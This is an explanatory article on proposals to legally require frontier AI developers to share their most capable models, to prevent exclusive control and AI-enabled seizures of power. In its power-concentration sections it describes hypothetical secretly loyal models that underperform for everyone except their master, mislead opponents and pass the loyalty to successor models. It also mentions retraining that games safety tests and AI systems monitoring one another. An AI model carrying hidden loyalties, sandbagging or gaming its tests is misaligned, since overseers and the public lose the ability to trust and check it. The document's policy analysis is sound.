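# Mandated sharing of frontier AI capabilities to prevent exclusive control

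## What frontier AI models are and who can use the best ones

Proposals for mandated sharing of frontier AI capabilities would legally require developers of the most capable AI systems to let governments, rival developers, auditors or the general public use them. The aim is to prevent exclusive control, in which one developer, or a few people within it, can use a capability that nobody else can use or match. Current laws on advanced AI in the European Union and American states do not require such sharing.

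A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not it has been released. As of December 2026, the strongest models available to the public are Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI and Gemini 4 from Google. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models. The best downloadable models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind.

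The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The November 11, 2026 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, compared with 169 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra. Within a week, Epoch AI scored GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. A model that only its developer can run does not appear on the scale unless the developer publishes results for it.

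Lawmakers wanted a definition of frontier AI that a company could check in advance, so they based it on the amount of computation used in training. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, counts a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need about three years to do that many. Because the threshold is fixed while the technology improves, it will eventually cover models that are far from the most advanced. The statute therefore requires a state department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to change the definition.

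### From training to public release

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, the model weights, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without its developer's involvement. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on unreleased models, put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion. A thief who copied the weights would have the trained model without paying that cost.

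A new model's first users are the staff of the company that trained it. They test it and use it to write the company's software, analyse experiments and generate training data for the next model. Using a model for real work inside the company that built it is called internal deployment. Papers differ on whether the term covers models that are also available to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for systems that only the developing organisation can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also includes models on public sale if they do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research. The wider definition is more useful for describing what happens inside the company, but exclusive control is only possible with a model, or a version of it, that outsiders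 cannot get.

AI companies can use their models heavily well before releasing them. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed that its staff widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of development, and that the preview version raised staff productivity fourfold on average. AI Frontiers reports that Google's engineers have an internal-only coding assistant trained on the company's own data.

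A developer may then move to a limited release, giving the model only to chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. AI Frontiers had argued for a similar use of the months before public release, so that security firms could find and fix software flaws before attackers could use an equally strong model. The last stage is public deployment, when any paying customer can use the model.

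Customers of the leading American companies usually get hosted access, which means the model stays on the developer's computers and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can log, limit or block those requests. If it notices a customer trying to use the model to break into a hospital's network, it can quickly close the account, but it can't cut off someone who has a copy of the model's weights.

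Developers keep models in-house for varying lengths of time before release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4 in 2023. AI Frontiers noted that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the company was holding back another model for months that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition.

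### Why developers hold models back

Testing, which few people object to, explains part of the delay, but fear of misuse explains more. Before releasing a model to the public, the developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and sets rules on its use. These safeguards take time to build, and they also make the public product different from the internal one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which companies use internally for research and which comply with any request. A helpful-only version would write working attack code that the public version refuses to write. Internal systems may also have permission to change the company's code or launch training runs, which no customer gets. A company can therefore release a model under the same name that its staff use and still keep some of its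 capability to itself.

Cost is a further reason, because running a trained model is expensive. The computing power this takes is called inference compute, and a chip that is serving customers is unavailable for research. One former researcher at a frontier company guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research worth $1,000,000 in salaries. If he is anywhere near right, a company short of chips gives up a good deal of research each time it sells use of its model. Charnock and colleagues add that more inference compute can make the same model far more capable, so an organisation with many chips can get more from the same weights than one with few.

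Competition is probably the reason that matters most for exclusive control. A model that can help build better models is worth more to an AI company than to almost any other customer, except the company's rivals. Stix and colleagues expect a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the leading company automates its own researchers' work, pulls further ahead, and has less and less reason to sell the models that gave it the lead. They thought some of the most advanced systems might be used only inside the company until they are retired.

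Releasing a model also exposes it to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rival could give a public model a few hundred thousand hard problems, collect the answers, and train its own model on them, acquiring some of the stronger model's abilities without access to its weights. Developers can also train a large model, never release it, and sell smaller, cheaper models distilled from it.

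### What AI researchers expect

That last prediction comes from a doctoral student interviewed for the most direct study of the question, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, including seven who then worked at frontier companies and four who had left one. They asked whether companies would publicly deploy models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed this, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six gave mixed answers, and three of them said it would vary by company.

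The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the looser claim that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for their own use. The two figures are compatible, since a participant could expect more internal use without expecting full withdrawal. Participants generally used "internal" to mean that a company would not sell the model or release it to the public, which left open whether a government would have it.

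Participants gave several reasons why laboratories might keep models internal, including preserving a competitive advantage (12 interviews), scarce computing power (10) and worry about capabilities spreading (six). In 10 interviews, participants cited financial pressure as a reason to release them. A startup founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy, because laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and investors want to see revenue. Participants in seven interviews raised government intervention, which one frontier researcher imagined as an FBI raid and others as mandatory access for government agencies. In four, participants discussed gains from trade. An AI company knows little about most industries, and may earn more by selling to people who do than by trying to automate everything itself. In three, participants doubted that any laboratory could keep a lead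 secret for long, given staff turnover, spying and parallel discovery.

The percentages deserve little weight. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted were not a random sample. One author alone developed the themes, and an AI model sorted the transcripts into the "internal", "public" and mixed groups. The numbers are also small, so "half" means ten people out of 20. The interviews are more than a year old, and events since then fit neither simple prediction. Competition has kept very strong models on public sale, but the companies selling them use stronger ones internally. The doctoral student's forecast, that companies would keep the full model for themselves and release lesser ones, looks closest so far, although outsiders can't easily tell how much of the difference comes from distillation and how much from ordinary release delays.

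Participants raised concentration of power as a worry in six interviews. One former frontier researcher feared that the first company to automate AI research would gain permanent control over the direction of AI. Almost all participants favoured transparency as a remedy, but they were split over fixed legal limits on what AI may do.

### What the law requires

Legislators, too, have chosen transparency. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to assess and reduce risk. All four jurisdictions regulate how developers manage and report danger, but none requires a developer to let customers, rivals or anyone else use its best model.

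The closest thing to such a duty is in the European Union. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to obtain access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, order corrections, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These powers let a regulator test a model but don't give anyone a right to use it.

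It is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that never leaves its developer. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market, and an explanatory clause excludes models used before then only for research, development and prototyping. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes two ways the duties could still apply. A company that builds its model into a working internal system might count as having placed it on the market, or a court might read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include a provider's use of a model in its own business. Kwon and Casper think the first route would cover most internal models in serious use, since useful work requires connecting the model to tools and infrastructure, but the boundaries remain untested. Even a covered company would tell the regulator less about an internal model. Under the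 code of practice that most of the relevant providers have signed, detailed reports on a model are due when it goes to market. Before that, the AI Office mainly sees a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, although providers must notify the European Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their models. The statute defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, but excludes giving it to an outside tester. Limited release to partners therefore counts as deployment, and the developer must publish a transparency report by the time of release. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a general account of how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must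 send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of that risk, normally every three months. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill removed the internal-use assessments from its public disclosure requirements.

New York followed closely with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The State Senate's text of the act has the same definition of "deploy," requires the same confidential summaries, and makes large developers register with the state. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both statutes call for a risk review before a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines "extensively." Kwon and Casper see a deeper weakness in that officials receive summaries written by the company and cannot independently check them. Illinois has gone further and will require a yearly outside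 audit, but only from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

These American rules slightly discourage sharing. A developer that releases a model must publish a report on it, while one that keeps the same model for its own staff must send a confidential summary to a state office. The extra paperwork is small, because the large developers already publish safety documents with their releases, and it probably matters little compared with a lead in AI research. The laws also allow a company to keep its best model to itself.

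## The argument against leaving advanced AI in one developer's hands

The people who would take that freedom away worry less about prices than about power. Their case comes mainly from three works of spring 2025. The fullest is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out how a handful of people could use AI to seize a country. Stix and colleagues arrived at a similar worry by studying what companies do with models they keep in-house. Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) is an essay by one of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario. By AGI, artificial general intelligence, he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Put together, their reasoning has five premises:

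1. AI will exceed top human experts in strategy, cyber operations, weapons development and AI research.
2. AI research automation can turn a small lead into a large one before outsiders notice.
3. Whoever alone holds such a lead could use it to escape the checks that other people and institutions now provide.
4. Giving others the capability restores those checks.
5. The restored checks are worth the costs of sharing.

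The argument needs all five premises, so confidence in one doesn't make up for doubts about another. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives all five together about a 33% chance. That could still be enough to act on, since Forethought thinks rulers who use AI to stay in power might keep it indefinitely.

### AI that outperforms the best experts

Forethought concedes that its scenarios need AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, and it relies on forecasts for the timing. Among the forecasts Stix and colleagues collected, Anthropic's chief executive thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, OpenAI's chief executive expected AGI before 2029, and Google DeepMind called 2030 plausible. Two independent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, gave dates between 2028 and 2043.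 Company heads have a reason to impress investors, so their dates deserve somewhat less weight, though the scientists' earliest date, 2028, falls within the companies' range.

The number of AI copies a company can run matters as well as their skill. Forethought estimates that if models become as efficient as the human brain for a given amount of computation, an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. They would work around the clock, and each might do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. One company could then put more labour into hacking or weapons design than the whole world does now. This assumes a large gain in efficiency, but the company would not need a model much cleverer than a good human expert.

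The four abilities in the premise may not arrive together. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes the training method behind most recent progress, in which a model attempts hard problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Hacking suits this method well because a computer can check whether attack code breaks into a system. Much AI research does too, because experiments produce scores. But nobody can run a coup repeatedly to see which plan works, and weapons need physical tests. So the premise looks strongest for cyber operations and AI research and weakest for political strategy. Forethought replies that automated AI research might bring all the abilities at around the same time, which would make the argument depend heavily on the second premise.

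### Whether a small lead would grow unseen

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival when its newest model doubles the speed of its research. In the six months before the rival gets an equally useful model, the leader makes a year's worth of ordinary progress and the rival makes half a year's. The gap therefore grows from six months of ordinary progress to twelve. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the usual 14 points a year, a 7-point lead becomes a 14-point lead. After that, both companies move at double speed and the gap stays at 14 points, although the rival is still six months behind by the calendar.

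The effect would be larger if each new model sped up research further, because the same six months would then contain years of progress at the ordinary pace. The delay could also lengthen because, as Forethought notes, a company far enough ahead could buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage them.

The best evidence on whether research has begun to accelerate like this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

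That figure is highly uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. On METR's main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

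*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, though buying more chips can also speed up a company. On a simple reading, Anthropic without AI help would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

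Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at the company, although AI was taking over some parts of the work with people still involved. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Then, in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. His remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, and he has an interest in promoting the laboratory, but the remark is more recent and few people are better placed to know.

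METR and Google may disagree partly because they measured different things. METR's figure covers tasks with clear answers, while Google looked at research from start to finish, where one slow human step can hold up everything else. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, had warned that benchmarks, the main data available, may not reflect how far companies have really automated their research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes a split between observers who expect full automation and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools. If METR's figure is even roughly right, the mundane view is hard to defend in Anthropic's case.

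However, if Anthropic has doubled its speed and its rivals haven't, its lead should be growing, yet OpenAI's best public model is about level with Anthropic's. OpenAI may have sped up too, or Anthropic's lead may exist only among unreleased models, which outsiders can't measure.

Outsiders might not learn in time how much AI is speeding up a developer's research. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed little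 catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

Outsiders did notice, but only because Anthropic gave them access, and nearly four months after the date of the models in question. At twice the old pace, a developer would make eight months of ordinary progress in that time. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

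Kokotajlo expects less openness as the stakes rise. In 2025 he guessed that developers typically announced a capability three to nine months after they first had it, and he predicted that leaders would hide AGI for longer, for fear of a public backlash, a shutdown or a more intense race. He says he could be wrong if the training method is hard to conceal, for example because the model learns from millions of customers. He compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Foreign spies may well learn of a developer's lead before the legislators who could act on it.

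### From a lead to unchecked power

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought identifies three risk factors that would weaken this check. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems openly loyal to them alone. Someone, most likely an executive at an AI company, could build a secret loyalty into a model and have each generation of models pass it on to the next. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or strategy.

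Mandated sharing is meant to prevent exclusive access to advanced AI. It might also help auditors find secret loyalties in AI systems, which they may be unable to do if their own AI is much weaker than the developer's. It does little to stop a president whose robot soldiers openly obey only him.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country's army is replacing soldiers with AI-controlled robots, while the president and a few officials keep the best hacking AI for themselves. When the legislature opposes him, the president hacks into the army's systems, disables some of the robots and uses the rest to impose martial law without having to persuade any soldiers to help.

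Goldstein and Salib give a reason to doubt that anyone would hold such a lead alone. AI may not be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Training a model is expensive and answering one more question costs very little, as in a natural monopoly, but training is still cheap relative to the market it opens up. They put GPT-5's training at perhaps $1 billion, the cost of serving ChatGPT's users nearer $5 billion, and OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue above $13 billion.

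AI developers that follow the leader spend far less on training than the leader did. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model for just over $5 million, excluding research costs. Goldstein and Salib cite an Epoch AI estimate that training costs halve every eight months. They also doubt that AI companies' early leads will grow as those of social networks did, because user data now contributes little to progress. In 2017 Google looked like the obvious monopolist, but two startups overtook it.

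Forethought expected rising costs, faster progress and government centralisation to shrink the field of leading AI developers. The record since then is mixed, because the leading group has neither shrunk nor grown. In April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a demanding science test, and the same three companies still lead.

The monopoly argument doesn't fully answer the third premise, though. Goldstein and Salib rely on followers matching today's best model in about six months, and they don't consider what happens when AI automates AI research. If research moved ten times faster, a rival six months behind would be missing five years of progress at the old pace. Competition also can't erode the advantage a developer gets from a model it never releases. The essay leaves open who will hold "other kinds of power", since it describes a future in which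 AI companies have profit margins as thin as grocery stores' but are still immensely powerful. According to Forethought, having several equally strong companies wouldn't remove the danger either, because a chief executive or senior official could still gain sole use of the best model inside any of them.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raise a different doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they argue that people and organisations, which change slowly, will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and seizing a country is a highly open-ended task.

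Their view is a strong objection to the military scenarios. Forethought describes four routes to a coup with military AI. Three require the armed forces to have already put autonomous weapons into wide use, and the fourth requires someone to build an arsenal in secret. Armies are slow to buy weapons, and manufacturing them takes time. Forethought replies that war or the threat of it could speed up the purchases, and that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

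Slow institutions offer less protection against a leader who uses AI to improve on familiar ways of gaining power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010 without any AI, and an elected leader with good enough advice can legally dismantle courts and electoral commissions. Stix and colleagues also think power built up unseen inside a company could disrupt democratic institutions gradually as well as abruptly. The third premise is therefore more believable for a gradual loss of checks on power than for a sudden robot coup, at least until armies automate.

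### Whether sharing restores the checks

Forethought argues that if everyone had the dangerous capabilities, different actors could keep each other in check. In the hacking scenario, a legislature with the same AI as the president could have found the flaws in the robots first and had the army fix them. Auditors could use tools as good as the developer's to search a model for hidden loyalties.

Mandated sharing works only if the recipients can use what they get. A legislature with access to a model gains very little if it lacks engineers or enough computing power to run the model at scale. Safeguards can also limit what recipients can do. If the shared version refuses to write attack code, auditors can't use it to learn what the company's own helpful-only version could break into. Under hosted access, recipients would depend on the goodwill of the company they are supposed to check.

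Sharing could even make things worse. Forethought points out that a secretly loyal model might help its master fully while underperforming for everyone else, or might give his opponents misleading advice. A law that put one developer's model into the legislature, the courts and the audit office would then spread the problem to all three. Forethought wants governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and a sharing mandate would need a similar requirement.

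Recipients may also collude with the developer, and the most obvious recipient, the White House, is a likely partner in abusing the capability. Kokotajlo argues that even company leaders bent on taking power would want to tell the White House about their AGI. If they didn't tell the president, a whistleblower could turn him against the project. But if they brought him in, on the grounds that the technology must be kept from China, he would regard the same whistleblower as a traitor.

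A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay argues that informing the president would only move the power from the company to him, since no existing process lets humanity decide what goals an advanced AI should have. That assumes nobody else could resist him. Courts, an opposition party or a rival company might be able to if they had comparable AI, and their interests conflict with his. Sharing the capability with more of these groups makes it harder to bring them all into a conspiracy, but it also gives thieves more places to steal it from, which raises the risk of misuse.

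### Whether the checks are worth the cost

Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI was bad for humanity because it would intensify a race that someone careless or power-hungry would win. He changed his mind mainly because he came to think the race was happening anyway, with rivals going about as fast as they could whether or not anyone announced anything. He also decided he had taken concentration of power too lightly, and that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse a lead in AGI. He says he isn't confident in any of this.

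Anthropic evidently disagrees that rival developers are already going as fast as they can. It told METR that its redactions aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company has its own reasons to guard such information, but if Anthropic is right, sharing would speed up its rivals.

Kokotajlo's proposal is also milder than what the fifth premise has to justify. He would have companies publish their internal models' scores and their safety arguments, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to every model still in internal use, for safety research. He expects this to bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to checking whether the models are safe. Foreign adversaries would learn little they hadn't already learned by spying, and terrorists would get no weights. The proposal would go a long way towards removing the danger that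 nobody knows what a company has. Publicity alone isn't enough if the danger is that nobody can match what the company has, and a mandate to share the capability itself has to justify larger risks.

Goldstein and Salib, drawing on the growth theory of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, argue that developers fund the next advance because they expect a few months of high profits from it. Rules that take those profits away, they say, could leave everyone with worse and more expensive AI. Their argument is about price and quality regulation, but it applies equally to requiring developers to share a new model immediately. People who want AI to advance more slowly might not object to weakening this incentive, and Goldstein and Salib say they sympathize with that concern.

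Nobody has credibly quantified either side of the comparison, and the answer probably differs by capability. Forethought itself does not accept the fifth premise for every capability. Ideally, it would give the public AI for general intellectual work and strategy. If that proved too dangerous, it would still give access to many people inside AI companies, their auditors, and both the executive and the legislature. It wants powerful hacking AI to be used to secure critical systems before any wide release, with several people monitoring its use. For weapons research, it wants substantial government oversight, which neither a company alone nor a small group of officials could provide.

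## What can be shared, with whom, and at what risk of misuse

Forethought varies its advice by capability because an AI hacking tool and an AI political strategist are dangerous in different ways. The danger also depends on what is shared. A law that required "sharing" might oblige a company to publish a test score or to post its model weights online, which are very different duties.

### From a test score to the weights

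The table runs from the least a developer could hand over to the most.

| What the developer shares | What the recipient can do | Whether the developer can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Information about a capability | Prepare for it, regulate it or try to match it, but not use it | No, though it goes out of date |
| Finished outputs, such as software patches | Use the results of one narrow task | Only future outputs |
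| Hosted access with safeguards | Use the model for anything it doesn't refuse | Yes |
| Hosted access without safeguards | Use the model for dangerous work too, while the developer watches | Yes, but not what the recipient has already made or learned |
| Permission to retrain a hosted model | Add abilities or train away refusals | Yes, if the retrained copy stays on the developer's computers |
| Model weights | Run, alter and copy the model out of the developer's sight | No |
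| The research behind the model | Build a similar model and then a better one, given enough computing power | No |

The transparency laws in California and New York require AI developers to share only information. Information such as benchmark scores lets outsiders prepare, but it doesn't give them the tools to defend a power grid.

A newer approach is to share a model's finished outputs without giving access to the model itself. In August 2026, Anthropic let business customers use Claude Mythos 5 to scan their code and suggest patches, though it would not sell them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer a model, and these customers cannot ask it for attack code. That restriction seems right for security work, although a skilled reader can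 tell from a patch where the flaw was. Sharing only outputs is a weak check on power, however, because a legislature that received only patches could secure its own computers but couldn't use the model to examine the developer's other models.

A developer can host the same model with and without safeguards. According to the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model. Any paying customer can use Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work, but only vetted security teams and life scientists can use Mythos. Fable scored 74.6% on one test of scientific research and Mythos scored 75.3%, so a customer doing ordinary research loses little by using Fable. A developer can therefore truthfully say that its best model is on public sale while letting only chosen organisations use the model's full hacking ability.

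Developers can easily withdraw hosted access, which helps against misuse but makes the access a poor check on power. In June 2026, after an American export order, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA lost its access to Mythos while some early testers, including Cisco, kept theirs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Withdrawal also can't remove what a recipient has already learned, such as serious flaws that a security team found while it had access.

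Retraining can undo safeguards. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that people with enough skill and computing power can retrain a released model to add or strengthen dangerous abilities. A developer that hosts the retraining can at least log it and test the result, though Forethought notes that a retraining process might find ways to game such tests.

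A recipient that has a model's weights can run the model without anyone's permission. Seger and colleagues point out that releasing weights publicly is irreversible. The developer can publish a corrected version, but malicious users have every reason to keep the old one. Sharing is also hard to reverse if the law names a single government agency as the recipient, because the agency can copy the files and thieves can steal them. The research behind a model is as hard to take back as the weights, and it stays useful longer because it also helps the recipient build the next model.

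### Who could receive it

A recipient is a useful check on the developer if it can use the capability and wouldn't join in abusing it. It must also be able to protect the capability from theft. Few candidates meet all three requirements.

Employees are the easiest to include because many already use and understand the internal models. But their employer can dismiss them or replace them with AI. Auditors can be more independent, but they need unusually deep access. Forethought wants them to see the model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the training code with its full change history, because giving a model a well-hidden loyalty may require very specific code.

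Forethought's possible recipients within government are officials in the executive, expert bodies such as AI safety institutes, and legislators, including several from every major party. Opposition parties matter because a president can usually count on his own party's support. But opposition parties are also likely to be easier targets for foreign spies than an AI company is.

Rival developers could make full use of a shared model because they have the engineers and chips to run it at scale. They would also probably notice if something was wrong with it. Forethought says that several developers of similar strength could have their AI systems monitor one another in high-stakes settings, which limits the harm from one company's secretly loyal models. However, rivals would also use a shared model to catch up with the developer that built it.

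Allied states could be a strong check, because a head of state can't dismiss a foreign government or order it to keep quiet. They also have their own armies and intelligence services. Giving everyone a capability rules out exclusive control of it, but also gives it to terrorists and ransomware gangs.

### One holder, several or everyone

Forethought uses a matrix to show the trade-off between the risk of a coup and the risk of proliferation when nobody, one actor, several actors or everyone has access to dangerous capabilities. It rates the coup risk as very high when only one actor has access, and strongly advises against that arrangement.

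Withholding a capability from everyone is safe only if nobody can get around the guardrails. An executive who can quietly switch them off could become its only user without anyone else knowing. Giving everyone access does the most to prevent a monopoly, but it also gives the capability to people who would misuse it. The remaining option is to give it to several trusted holders and have more than one party monitor how they use it. Forethought recommends this only for dangerous capabilities because it thinks the public could have most others with negligible risk.

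The right group to share with depends on the capability. Forethought would not share military capabilities widely, and would extend government oversight of weapons research to factories that could make weapons, whatever their stated purpose. This oversight would cover a general-purpose drone factory if its owner could quickly and discreetly convert it to make weapons.

Hacking capabilities would go first to people securing AI companies, the military and the bodies that oversee AI developers. Inside an AI company, Forethought would keep this work away from executives and from staff who do the later stages of training, because they are well placed to insert secret loyalties. It also worries that a defender might find a flaw and keep it for later use. It suggests having several people oversee the work, so that nobody alone knows about an important flaw, or having an AI watch the defender until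 someone has verifiably patched the flaw.

Forethought would share AI research capabilities with employees and auditors, so that nobody could give an AI a secret loyalty too sophisticated for the others to detect. It would share strategic capabilities most widely, and even if the public couldn't have them, every political party and foreign governments would.

A single general-purpose model can hack, do research and plan a campaign, so treating these abilities separately depends on safeguards that block one without affecting the rest. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos suggests that developers can do this reasonably well for hacking, though the filters still block some harmless work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes continuing efforts to stop them from interfering with secure coding. Strategy would be much harder to filter because, as Forethought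 notes, some steps towards a coup are continuous with legal activities such as lobbying.

### How leakage grows with the number of holders

Suppose that each holder has a probability p of leaking or misusing a capability in a given year, and that one holder's failure has no bearing on another's. One holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all n holders do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

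1 − (1 − p)^n

If each holder independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails that year is 9.6% with 10 holders, 63% with 100 and 87% with 200. For 200 holders to carry the same risk as 10, each would have to fail only about once in 2,000 years.

Many holders use the same cloud companies, contractors and operating systems, so their failures aren't independent, and a single flaw could expose dozens of them together. For a given p, this makes the chance of at least one failure smaller than the formula gives. If either everyone leaks or nobody does, 100 holders are no riskier than one. But p probably rises as the group grows, because a careful developer picks its best-guarded partners first. The formula also treats all failures alike, even though a developer can close a hosted account that a criminal gets into, while nobody can recall stolen weights.

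The risk that a sole holder abuses the capability is a reason to add holders. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 10% chance of being willing to take part in an abuse of power, and that the abuse succeeds only if every holder takes part. If their choices are independent, the chance of abuse is 10% with one holder, 1% with two and 0.1% with three, while the yearly chance of a leak rises only from 1% to 3%. The real drop would be smaller because collusion, like leakage, is not independent across holders. A company and a president, for example, may want the same thing. Still, the first few extra holders provide most of the protection against abuse, provided their interests conflict, and each further holder mainly adds another way for the capability to leak. If a leak would be catastrophic, that favours a handful of well-chosen holders over hundreds.

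### Project Glasswing

Anthropic shared a dangerous capability with a chosen group when it gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes the model as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

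Anthropic decided against a general release. On April 7, 2026 it announced access for 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free use. The partners included a direct rival, Google, which develops its own frontier models, but Google could use the model only for defensive work.

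In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the criterion was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. If each holder independently had a 1% chance of failure per year, growing from 50 holders to 200 would raise the yearly chance of at least one failure from about 39% to 87%.

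The first known failure came on the day Anthropic launched the programme, when a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting unreleased models. Because contractors also hold access, a count of official recipients understates n.

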